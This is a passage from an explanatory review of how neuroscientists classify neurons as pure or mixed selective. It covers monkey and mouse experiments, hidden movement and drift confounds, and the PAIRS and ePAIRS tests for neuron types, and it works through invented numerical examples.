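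Adding variables makes false positives more likely. Three variables have four possible interactions, one for each pair and one for all three together. If an analyst calls a neuron nonlinear mixed when any of the four is significant at 0.05, a neuron with no interactions has about a 19% chance of being mislabeled, again assuming independent tests.

### The object sequence experiment

The best-known evidence for nonlinear mixing in prefrontal cortex comes from Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They analysed 237 neurons from two monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two different pictures (the cues) from a set of four. In the recognition version of the task, the animal then saw another sequence and had to release a bar if the two sequences matched. In the recall version, it saw three pictures at once and had to look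 at the two it remembered, in their original order. The four possible first cues, three remaining second cues and two task types make 24 conditions.

Rigotti and colleagues first tested whether the population carried information that would be lost by labeling neurons one at a time. They altered the recorded responses to remove classical selectivity for a task variable, so that no neuron's average firing rate differed between that variable's values. They could still decode the variable from the population.

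This is possible because equal averages can hide differences between individual conditions. In the previous section's mouse example, the match neuron and the fruit neuron each have the same average rate for both breath smells, but together they respond differently to all four conditions. A decoder that can tell the conditions apart can also identify the breath smell. A single linear readout cannot sort every condition correctly, because its total has the same average for both values of the variable.

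The team then estimated the population's dimensionality from the number of ways in which linear classifiers could sort the conditions. With 24 conditions, the maximum is 24, including one dimension for the offset from the origin. A population of pure neurons can reach at most $1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8$, with one dimension for the offset, three for each four-valued cue, and one for task type. Simulated pure neurons stayed below 8, while the population based on the recordings reached 24. Linear mixed neurons would not raise the limit of 8, because their responses are sums of pure ones. The extra dimensions therefore had to come from interactions between task variables.

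Rigotti and colleagues reached the figure of 24 by enlarging the population with neurons resampled from the recorded ones. The figure therefore estimates what a larger population with similar responses could do. The 237 recorded neurons did not reach the maximum by themselves.

The dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made errors. This connects nonlinear mixing to behaviour more directly than a count of mixed neurons could, but the connection is a correlation. A lapse of attention, for example, could both reduce the dimensionality and cause the error.

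Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, in *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties*, used recordings from the same experiment to test whether random connections could explain the mixing. From 248 neurons, they kept the 90 with at least 10 trials in every condition and an average rate of at least one spike per second. Their simulated neurons received random connections from inputs representing the two cues and the task type. To make the comparison fair, they matched the recordings' trial-to-trial noise and simulated 90 neurons for 10 trials per condition.

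The random model had significantly less nonlinear mixing than the recordings. Adding a simple form of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, raised the mixing to the level in the recordings. A percentage from a simulation, such as the 99.9% reported for another random network, is comparable with one from recordings only if the noise and the number of trials are similar.

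### Describing the sequences by object and order

The labels in this experiment depend on describing each sequence by its first and second cue. We could also describe it by which pair of objects the monkey saw and in what order. Call the objects A, B, C and D, and let "order" mean whether they appeared alphabetically. Here are two invented neurons, with rates in spikes per second for four of the twelve sequences:

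| Sequence | Neuron that fires for A first | Neuron that fires for A anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | 15 | 15 |
| B then A | 5 | 15 |
| C then D | 5 | 5 |
| D then C | 5 | 5 |

If the variables are first cue and second cue, the "A first" neuron is pure for the first cue. The "A anywhere" neuron is linear mixed, because A adds 10 spikes per second in either position. If the variables are pair and order, the "A anywhere" neuron becomes pure for the pair. The "A first" neuron becomes nonlinear mixed, because order changes its firing for A and B but not for C and D.

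The experiment also never showed a monkey the same object twice in a sequence, and such sequences would help to choose between these descriptions. If the "A anywhere" neuron adds the effects of the two cues, it should fire at 25 for A followed by A, but if it detects whether A was present, it should fire at 15. Leaving out repeats also makes the two cues statistically dependent, because the first cue rules out one object as the second.

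The evidence from dimensionality depends less on the choice of variables than the labels of single neurons do. The population has 24 dimensions however the task is described, though the maximum number that pure neurons could produce varies with the description. With pair, order and task type as the variables, that limit is $1 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 8$, the same as before. If we treat the whole sequence as one variable with twelve values, the limit is $1 + 11 + 1 = 13$, because a neuron that responds only to A followed by B is then pure. A population with 24 dimensions must therefore contain nonlinear mixed neurons under all three descriptions, although which neurons those are may depend on the description. Only a description that merges sequence and task type into a single variable with 24 values would make every neuron pure.

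### When two main effects count as pure

The differing conventions for additive neurons also affect these experiments. Lindsay and colleagues say that a neuron with effects of task type and second cue, but no interaction between them, has pure selectivity for both. *Compositionality of social gaze* and Dang, Li and colleagues would call it linear mixed. Lindsay and colleagues in effect label the terms of the ANOVA, so one neuron can have several labels, while the other two give each neuron a single label:

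| Significant terms | One label per neuron | One label per term |
|---|---|---|
| One main effect | Pure | Pure for that variable |
| Two main effects | Linear mixed | Pure for each variable |
| Interaction only | Nonlinear mixed | Mixed for that combination |
| Main effect and interaction | Nonlinear mixed | Pure for the variable and mixed for the combination |

Labelling by term can count the same neuron as both pure and mixed, so its percentages need not add up to 100.

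The choice of rule also affects how results sound. In the gaze experiment, pairs of macaques looked freely at each other or at an object while researchers recorded from one of them. One variable was what the recorded monkey looked at. The other was its "social state", high or low, which the researchers inferred from how often it looked at the partner's face or the object during 100-second periods. All four recorded regions contained pure neurons, but only the basolateral amygdala and the anterior cingulate gyrus had a significant proportion of linear mixed neurons. These were also the only regions where a decoder trained on either variable still worked when the other variable changed.

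Removing the linear mixed neurons from these two regions made the decoders generalise less well, so the researchers conclude that linear mixing supports generalisation. Under the other rule, the same neurons would count as pure for two variables, and the researchers would conclude that pure selectivity supports generalisation. Both conclusions fit the argument that additive responses generalise well, whereas interactions can prevent generalisation. The result is weaker evidence that combining the variables in single neurons helps, because removing these neurons also removes information about each variable.

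*Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* (Tang, Herikstad and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a further problem that treating epoch as a variable can create. Two monkeys remembered where a target had appeared, saw a distractor somewhere else, and after another delay looked at the remembered location. Some of the 226 prefrontal neurons preferred one location before the distractor and a different one after it. Tang and colleagues call these neurons nonlinear mixed, which is how they would also be classified in an ANOVA of location and epoch.

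But Tang and colleagues also suspected that the animals began to prepare the eye movement only after the distractor. The monkey always had to look at the location it remembered, so a regression could not separate memory from preparation. The team instead assumed that the two signals were as independent as possible and separated the activity in the two delays on that basis. One component was present throughout, though it was 65% as strong in the second delay as in the first. The other appeared mostly in the second delay and resembled a component of the activity just before the eye movement (a correlation of 0.62), which supports their view that it reflects preparation.

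An invented neuron shows what this could do to a label:

| | Target on the left | Target on the right |
|---|---|---|
| First delay | 15 | 5 |
| Second delay | 15 | 15 |

The interaction contrast is 10, so the neuron is nonlinear mixed for location and epoch. But its rate could also be described as a baseline of 5, plus 10 if the animal remembers the left and plus 10 if it is preparing to look right. Under that description, the neuron is linear mixed for remembered location and planned movement. Testing this would require trials in which the animal prepares to look somewhere other than the place it remembers.

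### Recordings before and after training

If nonlinear mixing helps an animal perform a complex task, training might increase it. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, tested this with recordings from six monkeys, four of which learned the tasks. Before training, the animals only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen while two stimuli appeared in succession, each shown for half a second and followed by a 1.5-second delay. The stimuli could differ in location in one version and in shape in the other.

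After training, the monkeys saw the same sequences but had to look at a green or a blue target to report whether the stimuli matched. The targets' positions varied, so the decision did not determine which way the monkeys looked. A harder version required both location and shape to match. The team classified neurons with two-way ANOVAs, using location or shape as one variable and either epoch or matching status as the other. They required at least 12 correct trials for each pair of stimuli.

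Training modestly increased the proportion of nonlinear mixed neurons in the location task but not in the shape task. The increase was largest in area 9/46, in the middle of the upper part of lateral prefrontal cortex. The harder task did not increase nonlinear mixing of shape with other variables. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues found no evidence that nonlinear mixing predicted performance, a result they contrast with earlier studies. In the experiment with the white squares, Dang, Li and colleagues found no appreciable difference in nonlinear mixing between correct and error trials, even after equalising the number of trials. However, they found that nonlinear mixing in prefrontal cortex grew stronger during a session, as the monkeys' performance improved.

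These null results don't directly contradict Rigotti and colleagues' finding that the dimensionality of the whole population fell on error trials, because Dang, Li and colleagues compared the strength of interactions in single neurons. If the neurons' interactions became more alike during errors, each could remain as strong as before while the population lost dimensions. The tasks also differed, and remembering an ordered pair of objects may rely more on nonlinear mixing than remembering a location does. Still, the null results count against the idea that performance on any complex memory task depends on how many neurons have a significant interaction.

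### Random and minimal selectivity

The learning experiment by Wójcik and colleagues, in which the exclusive-or of a colour and a shape predicted reward, offers a way to study selectivity without sorting neurons into classes. Their regression uses colour, shape and the exclusive-or as three variables:

$$r = r_0 + \alpha\,\text{colour} + \beta\,\text{shape} + \gamma\,\text{XOR}.$$

The researchers represent each neuron as a point with coordinates $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and compare the distribution of the points at each stage of learning with two models. With random selectivity, the coordinates vary independently and by the same amount, so the points form a spherical cloud. With minimal selectivity, the neurons respond only to the exclusive-or, so the points lie along the $\gamma$ axis.

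Wójcik and colleagues show mathematically that the minimal model results from making the exclusive-or as easy to decode as possible while keeping firing rates low. They also trained artificial networks of 400 units to predict the reward. Networks trained with a large penalty on activity developed minimal selectivity, while those trained without one had random selectivity.

The researchers compared the recordings with the models by calculating how much each coordinate varied across neurons and how the coordinates varied together. For example, if the total variance is 3, random selectivity gives colour, shape and exclusive-or a variance of 1 each, while minimal selectivity gives all 3 to exclusive-or. A population with variances of 0.5 for colour, 0.5 for shape and 2 for exclusive-or, and no correlations between coordinates, is halfway between the two. In the first of four learning stages,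 the recorded population resembled the random model. By the last stage, it had moved significantly away from that model and towards the minimal one (P < 0.001 for both).

This comparison avoids some of the problems with labels. It needs no significance threshold, and changing which two of the three variables we treat as basic only renames the axes. However, the shapes also varied in width, which was unrelated to reward, so there were eight conditions and four more contrasts that the three axes do not capture.

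Noise is still a concern, because similar errors in all three coordinates make any cloud look more spherical. But noise probably doesn't explain the whole result, because decoders could read out all three variables early in learning. Wójcik and colleagues also checked that their regression could recover both kinds of selectivity from simulated rates at various noise levels. They had an average of about 238 trials per condition for one monkey and 105 for the other, far more than the minimum of 12 in the training study.

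In a second experiment, the researchers added two new colours that followed the same rule. Blue or pink meant that one shape would be rewarded, while green or khaki meant that the other would. They described the four colours by two variables, context (which shape was rewarded) and stimulus set (old or new colours), plus their interaction. While only the colour was on the screen, context was the only one of these that mattered for predicting reward.

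The population first responded strongly to whether the colours were new, then resembled the random model, and finally moved towards encoding context alone. Early on, a neuron's context preference with the old colours did not predict its preference with the new ones (a correlation of −0.15, not significantly different from zero). By the last stage, the correlation was 0.37. Context was about as easy to decode early as late, so the change was mainly in how the neurons represented it.

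Wójcik and colleagues also reanalysed older recordings from four monkeys that learned to report whether two shapes matched. Learning again moved the population towards minimal selectivity, in a task where both match and nonmatch trials could bring a reward. This seems to conflict with Dang, Jaffe and colleagues' finding that training on a shape-matching task did not increase nonlinear mixing, but the two analyses treat a match differently. Wójcik and colleagues treat it as the exclusive-or of the two shapes, while Dang, Jaffe and colleagues include matching status as a basic variable in their ANOVA. A neuron that responds to any match is therefore nonlinear mixed in the first analysis and pure in the second. Training could produce many such neurons without increasing the number that Dang, Jaffe and colleagues count as nonlinear mixed.

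Wójcik and colleagues' results are in similar tension with those of Rigotti and colleagues, since dimensionality fell with learning in the first experiment and was higher on correct trials in the second. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference. Their monkeys saw the complete task from the first session, whereas many other experiments teach complex tasks in parts or alternate between rules in blocks. Their task also required monkeys to track less information. To predict reward, a monkey needed only one two-valued variable, the exclusive-or, while the object sequence task required it to track both objects, their order and the task type. Even a population that represented only relevant information could therefore need many more dimensions in the object sequence task.

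## Checking for variables that were not measured

An ANOVA can attribute a neuron's activity only to the variables included in the model. During an experiment, animals also lean, sniff, blink and grow tired. If any of these correlates with the stimulus or the choice, an analysis that omits it will attribute its effects on the neuron to the task. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it can make a neuron look mixed when neither task variable affects it directly.

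### A neuron that follows only a movement

Suppose an animal sees a stimulus on the left or right and then chooses a side. Let $s$ be −1 for a left stimulus and +1 for a right one, and let $c$ describe the choice in the same way. The animal also leans to one side by an amount

$$m = s + c + u,$$

where $u$ is −1 or +1 at random and has nothing to do with the task. One neuron follows only the lean, firing at $r = 10 + 2m$ spikes per second. An experimenter who doesn't record the lean finds these averages:

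| | Left choice | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Left stimulus | 6 | 10 |
| Right stimulus | 10 | 14 |

A regression on stimulus ($s$) and choice ($c$) gives $r = 10 + 2s + 2c$, so the neuron looks linear mixed. Each coefficient equals the variable's own effect on the neuron (0) plus the lean's effect (2) times how much the lean changes with that variable (1). If the experimenter adds the lean ($m$) to the regression, the coefficients of $s$ and $c$ fall to zero and $m$ gets a coefficient of 2.

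This works only because of $u$. After a right stimulus and a right choice, the lean is 3 or 1 and the neuron fires at 16 or 12. After a right stimulus and a left choice, the lean is 1 or −1 and the neuron fires at 12 or 8. Trials with the same lean have the same rate, whatever the animal chose. Without $u$, the lean would always equal $s + c$, and the formulas $10 + 2m$, $10 + 2s + 2c$ and $10 + m + s + c$ would give the same rate on every trial, so no number of trials could distinguish them. "Pure for the lean" and "mixed for stimulus and choice" would then describe the same facts, as with the sums and differences of offers discussed earlier. With $u$, the two hypotheses predict different rates on individual trials.

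Timing can cause the same problem. *Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex* points out that responses to two events cannot be separated if the events are always the same interval apart. Experimenters can avoid this by varying the delay between them.

The lean can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose another neuron fires at 15 if $m$ is above 2 and at 5 otherwise. The lean exceeds 2 only on half of the trials with a right stimulus and a right choice, so the neuron's average is 10 in that condition and 5 in the other three. The interaction contrast is 5, and the neuron looks nonlinear mixed. If the experimenter adds a linear term for $m$ to the regression, the main effects disappear but the interaction contrast stays at 5, because a straight line can't describe a threshold. The contrast falls to zero only if the model has a separate term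 for each size of lean. Controlling for movement in the usual linear way can therefore still leave a movement neuron looking nonlinear mixed.

Imperfect measurement also leaves some of the bias. If a camera records the lean with random error that has the same variance as $u$, the regression for the first neuron gives stimulus, choice and measured lean a coefficient of 1 each.

### Comparing nested models

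Now compare the first lean neuron with a task neuron that fires at $10 + 2s + 2c$ and ignores the lean. Give the lean neuron random noise with a variance of 8 and the task neuron noise with a variance of 12. If all combinations of $s$, $c$ and $u$ are equally common, the two neurons have the same average in every condition and the same total variance, 20. We can still tell them apart by fitting nested models, in which a larger model contains all the variables of a smaller one:

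| Share of variance explained | Lean neuron | Task neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Task variables only | 40% | 40% |
| Lean only | 60% | 27% |
| Task variables and lean | 60% | 40% |
| Unique to the task variables | 0% | 13% |
| Unique to the lean | 20% | 0% |

A variable's unique contribution is the amount of explained variance the full model loses when that variable is removed. The lean by itself predicts 27% of the task neuron's variance because it is correlated with the task, but its unique contribution is zero. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) therefore treat the variance a variable explains by itself as an upper bound on the linear information it provides, and its unique contribution as a lower bound.

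Researchers film the animal during the recording and convert each video frame into a set of numbers. They then fit a model of the neuron's activity using both task and movement variables, often with time-shifted copies to capture delayed responses. They test the model on data that was not used to fit it, because even irrelevant variables improve the fit to the data used for fitting. Finally, they remove one variable, or scramble its timing, and measure how much worse the predictions become. To test whether a neuron mixes stimulus and choice nonlinearly, they should remove only the interaction between the two variables.

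Movement appears to explain more neural activity when it is described better. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, compared three ways of predicting neural activity from videos of mice. The simplest tracked only the nose, tongue and jaw. A neural network trained to predict activity directly from the video explained over four times as much variance on average. An experimenter who tracks only a few body parts may therefore leave most of the movement-related activity unexplained.

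### How much movement explains in mice

Musall and colleagues trained mice to report whether lights or clicks came from the left or the right. They distinguished the movements the task required, such as grabbing handles and licking a spout, from uninstructed ones such as whisking. They imaged the upper surface of the cortex in 11 mice and more than 13,000 single neurons in 10 mice. The figures below are percentages of variance:

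| | Cortical surface, alone | Cortical surface, unique | Single neurons, alone | Single neurons, unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task variables | 17.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| Instructed movements | 17.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 1.2 |
| Uninstructed movements | 38.3 | 17.8 | 32.6 | 21.2 |

The full models explained 41.2% of the variance on the cortical surface and 37.0% in single neurons. These percentages refer to moment-by-moment activity on single trials, much of which disappears when researchers average over trials. In the primary visual cortex, the task variables explained most features of the average response, so the percentages don't imply that trial averages mostly reflect movement.

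In other areas, movement affected the averages too. The average activity of neurons in a frontal motor area called ALM rose smoothly in the second half of the trial, which could be mistaken for a single growing decision signal. The model attributed the rise to the task while the stimulus was on, then mainly to uninstructed movements during the delay, with instructed movements adding more around the response. Musall and colleagues also found two neurons that, like the invented lean and task neurons, had similar average time courses, although one mostly reflected the task and the other uninstructed movements.

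Training can make this problem worse. As mice learned the task over ten weeks, they made fewer uninstructed movements, but those movements became more closely aligned with events in the trial. A neuron whose activity reflects only movement could therefore seem to become selective for the task, which could distort any comparison of recordings made before and after training.

Movement also predicts neural activity when there is no task. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that were free to run on a floating ball. Sixteen components of facial movement predicted 21% of the variance in the neurons' shared activity, or 31% of the reliable variance. In recordings from eight probes across the brain, facial movement predicted an average of about 22% of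 the total variance.

When the mice saw images, the same neurons carried information about the images and about the animals' behaviour. The share of a neuron's variance that the images explained was almost unrelated to the share that behaviour explained (a correlation of −0.18). If an experimenter varied only the images and didn't film the mice, a mixed neuron that responded to both images and movement would look pure for the image, and its response to movement would look like noise.

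A hidden variable can also cancel a real effect. Suppose a neuron fires at $10 + 4s + 2c - 2m$, and this time the lean is $m = c + u$. The choice terms cancel, leaving $10 + 4s - 2u$, so a regression on stimulus and choice would show only an effect of stimulus.

Even movement that is unrelated to the task can hide mixing, because it makes firing rates noisier. The reward neuron from earlier sections had a 24% chance of showing a significant interaction with 10 trials per condition. If movement caused half of the neuron's trial-to-trial variance and the experimenter removed that half, the chance would rise to 43%.

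Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 50,000 neurons across the mouse brain. Their mice heard a tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked left or right. Video predicted activity best in the medulla, a part of the brainstem that helps control the face. It explained 17.6% of the variance there, compared with 10.4% in the midbrain.

A classifier could also predict the mouse's choice from the video before the mouse made it. Late in the tone and during the delay, it scored 0.66 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some mice moved a paw before licking left, for instance, while others moved their jaws. The classifier did well in some sessions and no better than chance in others.

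Because the classifier sometimes failed to predict the mouse's choice from video, Wang and colleagues could separate choice from movement. They compared trials in which the mouse made the same choice but the classifier predicted different ones. In one session, the prediction differed from the mouse's choice on 133 of 348 correct trials. The activity of some neurons tracked the choice regardless of the prediction, while that of others tracked the movements. ALM had 4.8 choice neurons for every movement neuron, compared with only 1.2 in the medulla.

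This is compatible with Musall and colleagues' results for ALM, where uninstructed movements contributed far more than the task, because the two teams measured different things. A neuron can fire more before left choices than before right ones, even with movement held constant, while most of its moment-by-moment fluctuation follows the animal's movements. Such a neuron still counts as selective for choice, although the fluctuation can make its selectivity harder to detect.

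*Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* reports that movement and posture alone could not explain how neurons in this frontal region of mice encoded the history of previous trials. Its models, which included both task and movement variables, predicted an average of 32.8% of the variance on held-out trials.

### Monkeys and the retinal image

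Movement explained very little of the activity in monkey visual cortex. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, filmed the faces and bodies of two macaques while recording 900 units in the first few visual areas. Adding movement to their model raised the explained variance only from 9.67% to 9.8%. The task and stimulus uniquely explained about eight times as much as movement and slow drift combined. In mouse visual cortex, by contrast, uninstructed movements uniquely explained far more than the task and stimulus.

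Even the small effect in monkeys came mostly from vision. Movement made a measurable unique contribution in 67% of units when the animals could move their eyes freely, but in only 5% when they kept their eyes on a fixed point, so that the researchers knew what image fell on the retina. Eye movements change that image, and the neurons respond to it. Because the model had left out the image, activity related to it was counted as a contribution from movement. A unique contribution from movement therefore doesn't prove that movement caused the activity.

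Talluri and colleagues acknowledge that uncontrolled retinal input could account for some of the effect in mice, but they expect a real difference between mice and monkeys. Premotor areas, which plan movements, send substantial direct input to the primary visual cortex in mice but not in monkeys. They also cite a mouse study of how visual cortex responds to sounds. These responses seem to reflect changes in the animal's state when sounds make it move, though researchers first took them as evidence that the area combines vision and hearing.

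There is more reason for concern in the prefrontal cortex, the source of much of the evidence for mixed selectivity. Talluri and colleagues cite work on macaques in which spontaneous body movements affected prefrontal activity about as much as instructed ones. Sébastien Tremblay and colleagues filmed macaques performing cognitive tasks while recording hundreds of neurons. According to the Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Brain Star Award winner Sébastien Tremblay*, many of the animals' spontaneous movements were highly correlated with the task, although the task didn't require them. Omitted-variable bias requires such a correlation, but finding one doesn't tell us how many neurons are mislabeled.

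Movement is less likely to explain all of the high dimensionality that Rigotti and colleagues found in the object sequence experiment. If neurons responded additively to the task variables and linearly to movement, each independent component of movement could add at most one dimension to the eight that pure neurons can produce. Reaching 24 dimensions would take 16 independent components, each varying across the conditions in its own nonadditive way. Neurons with thresholds for movement could produce 24 dimensions with fewer components, so this argument doesn't rule movement out.

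### Slow drift

A neuron's recorded rate can also change gradually over a session because the animal tires or the electrode shifts. This matters whenever a task variable changes slowly too. In Kaufman and colleagues' imaginary experiment, for example, the context stays the same for whole stretches of the session. Suppose a pure pitch neuron fires at 5 spikes per second for low tones and 15 for high ones, but by the second context the electrode misses a fifth of its spikes:

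| | First context | Second context |
|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 5 | 4 |
| High pitch | 15 | 12 |

The interaction contrast is −2, so with enough trials the neuron would count as nonlinear mixed for pitch and context. Switching between contexts many times would make this classification much less likely.

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) describes this kind of problem in research on the striatum, a region below the cortex. Neuroscientists had recorded neurons there while animals learned which action brought more reward, and reported that the neurons encode action value. The paper showed that even weak correlations over time in a neuron's activity can make it seem to encode action value when it does not.

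Suppose an action has a low value for 100 trials and a high value for the next 100, while a neuron's firing rate drifts steadily from 8 to 12 spikes per second for reasons unrelated to the value. The rate averages 9 in the first half and 11 in the second. If single-trial rates vary with a standard deviation of 5, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors, and an ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.005. But the test treats the 200 trials as independent evidence, even though the value changed only once and any steady upward drift would have matched that change.

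Researchers can check such a result by comparing the neuron's activity with value sequences from other sessions, which can't have influenced it. If many of those sequences fit the activity as well as the real one does, the real sequence's fit is not evidence that the neuron encodes value.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also argue that existing experiments could not distinguish action value from other decision variables, a problem of variable choice rather than drift. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021) later defended the existence of action-value signals. A subsequent paper, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, reports recordings of 5,109 units in the striatum of eight mice and concludes that stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to create action-value signals in some of those units.

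Testing a model on held-out data doesn't always protect it from drift. If the held-out trials are scattered among the training trials, each has neighbours with similar drift, so any slowly changing variable that happens to match the drift in the training trials will also predict the held-out ones. Talluri and colleagues instead held out continuous blocks of the session. They also added a smooth drift term to the model to keep other variables from accounting for slow changes in the recording.

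Both precautions were departures from the method used in mice, so drift may account for some of the variance that the mouse studies attribute to movement. One of Musall and colleagues' example neurons fluctuated slowly over about 40 minutes, and movement predicted those fluctuations well. But two slow signals rise and fall only a few times in 40 minutes, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if all the data points were independent.

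A drift term can also absorb part of a real signal if the value of an action changes slowly and a neuron's activity follows it.

### Movements that express a decision

A regression can also attribute a real decision signal to movement variables. Suppose an animal's preference for the right option, $d$, is −3, −1, 1 or 3. The animal chooses right if $d$ is positive, and its body leans by exactly $d$. A neuron that encodes the decision fires at $10 + 2d$. A regression on choice and body lean gives choice a coefficient of zero and lean a coefficient of 2, because lean equals $d$ and choice gives only its sign. The neuron looks like a movement neuron, even though the movement is a by-product of the signal it encodes.

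Wang and colleagues acknowledge that uninstructed movements might be part of how an animal solves a task. In their data, mice tended to perform better in sessions where the video predicted their choices well (a correlation of 0.33). Such movements don't seem necessary for the task, since several mice performed well even though the classifier found no choice-related movement. But the cameras did not show posture or the hind legs, so they may have missed some relevant movements.

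Timing can help identify neurons that sense movement, because their activity should lag behind it. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, video from about 13 milliseconds earlier best predicted activity in somatosensory areas, as expected of such neurons. In ALM, video from about 9 milliseconds later was the best predictor. But a neuron whose activity leads a movement could either command the movement or encode the decision behind it.

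Separating those possibilities requires an intervention. For example, tilting the platform under the hypothetical animal would change the firing rate of a neuron that senses the lean but not of one that encodes the decision. To distinguish a decision neuron from one that commands the lean, the experimenter would have to train the animal to make the same decisions while leaning the other way.

Without such experiments, the gap between the two bounds measures how much remains uncertain. For Musall and colleagues' single neurons, the task variables explain 12.3% of the variance alone and 1.8% uniquely. The other 10.5 percentage points could reflect the task, the movements or both. If a neuron's choice effect disappears when we add movement to the model, we should call its selectivity for choice unresolved rather than conclude that it responds only to movement.

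## Testing whether neurons fall into distinct types

Labelling neurons one at a time as pure or mixed doesn't tell us whether they come in types, meaning separate groups of response profiles with few in between. Pure and mixed neurons can each form groups or fail to, as four invented populations illustrate:

| | Groups | No groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pure neurons | Half respond only to pitch and half only to context | Each prefers one position on a track, and the preferred positions cover the track evenly |
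| Mixed neurons | A high pitch adds 10 spikes per second in every neuron, while the right-richer context adds 6 in half of them and subtracts 6 in the others | The effects of pitch and context vary independently from neuron to neuron |

Kaufman and colleagues think the difference could matter to the rest of the brain. If neurons form groups, they may have fixed roles, and other areas may read them in a largely fixed way. In a category-free population, other areas could read the same neurons differently as the animal's needs change. Real populations probably lie somewhere between these extremes, so researchers need a statistical test.

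### Measuring the angles between profiles

In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) introduced a four-step test called PAIRS (Projection Angle Index of Response Similarity).

First, the researchers describe each neuron by a list of numbers, such as its average firing rate in each condition or its regression coefficients for the task variables. They often reduce long lists to a few dimensions. Each list defines an arrow from the origin.

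Second, they calculate the angle between every pair of arrows. For profiles $x$ and $y$, the angle $\theta$ satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{x \cdot y}{|x|\,|y|}.$$

The angle between two neurons doesn't depend on how strongly they respond. For example, the angle is zero between a neuron with effects of 10 for pitch and 5 for context and a neuron with effects of 4 and 2.

Third, they average the angles between each neuron and its nearest neighbours, the few neurons at the smallest angles to it. Fourth, they simulate many populations that have no groups and repeat the calculation on each. If the average angle is smaller in the recorded population than in nearly all of the simulated ones, the recorded neurons are more tightly packed than expected by chance.

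Suppose eight neurons have profiles of two numbers, so that their directions are points on a circle, and we measure the angle from each neuron to only its nearest neighbour. If the neurons form four tight pairs, at 0 and 10 degrees, 90 and 100 degrees and so on, every angle is 10 degrees. For random directions, the median angle is about 17 degrees. For evenly spaced neurons, every angle is 45 degrees, so a population without groups can also be more regularly spaced than a random one.

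Small angles between neurons' profiles don't explain why the neurons are alike. If many neurons follow the animal's leaning and nobody records that leaning, they will have similar profiles for stimulus and choice, and the test will find a group.

### Round and elliptical null populations

The simulated populations are called the null, and their shape affects the test's result. PAIRS uses a round null, in which profiles are equally likely to point in any direction. ePAIRS, a later version, uses an elliptical null, a bell-shaped distribution stretched to match how much the recorded profiles vary in each direction.

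Suppose a population has no groups, and the effects of choice and stimulus both follow bell curves centred on zero across neurons, with standard deviations of 4 spikes per second for choice and 1 for the stimulus. Half of the neurons then point within 14 degrees of the choice axis, compared with 16% if the standard deviations were equal. With enough neurons, PAIRS will report clumping, although the only structure is that choice has stronger effects than the stimulus. ePAIRS will usually report no clumping, because its null distribution has the same unequal spread.

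The elliptical null can also hide real groups. Suppose half of the neurons have choice effects around 4 and half around −4, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and their stimulus effects vary around zero with the same standard deviation. About two thirds of the neurons then point within 14 degrees of the choice axis. The round null predicts 16%, but the elliptical null predicts 51% because the two groups themselves stretched the cloud. ePAIRS would therefore need many more neurons to detect the groups than a test against the round null.

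The test with a round null is thus more likely to find groups than the test with an elliptical null, but neither proves that separate groups exist. If most neurons have one large effect and several small ones, their profiles concentrate near the axes, and ePAIRS can reject its null even if no gaps separate the profiles near one axis from those near another.

### Category-free parietal cortex and orbitofrontal types

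Raposo and colleagues recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions based on more than one sense. Task variables and the timing of responses were distributed randomly across neurons, with no evidence of categories. The population's activity also occupied different dimensions during decisions than during movement. They concluded that one network can serve both purposes if other areas decode its activity differently at different times.

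Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, reached the opposite conclusion about the orbitofrontal cortex of rats. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger. One side offered a larger reward, and the larger reward switched sides every 80 trials. A rat could earn the most water by going to the side indicated by the odours when it was confident and to the side with the larger reward when it wasn't. According to the Japanese press release *適切な意思決定を可能にする神経回路* (2019), the neurons fell into nine groups.

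Hirokawa and colleagues formed the groups without using a theory of how the rats chose. They then fitted a simple model of choice to the rats' behaviour and found that each group's profile matched one variable in it, such as decision confidence. They also found that neurons projecting to the striatum carried a sustained signal of one variable, integrated value. This ties a response type to a physical connection, which clustering alone could not do.

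The difference between the null distributions in PAIRS and ePAIRS is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since it should, if anything, have pushed the results the other way. Raposo and colleagues found no groups with PAIRS, which detects them more easily, while Hirokawa and colleagues found groups with the stricter ePAIRS.

### Groups with and without candidate variables

Onken and colleagues used a different method for their recordings from monkeys choosing between two juices. They sorted the neurons twice, once by the similarity of their responses and once by which candidate variable each neuron encoded. They measured agreement between the sortings with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical sortings and about 0 for chance agreement. If the neurons encode separate variables, the two sortings should agree. If the neurons' responses vary continuously, without distinct groups,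 the first sorting still has to divide them somewhere, and there is little reason for those divisions to match the second sorting.

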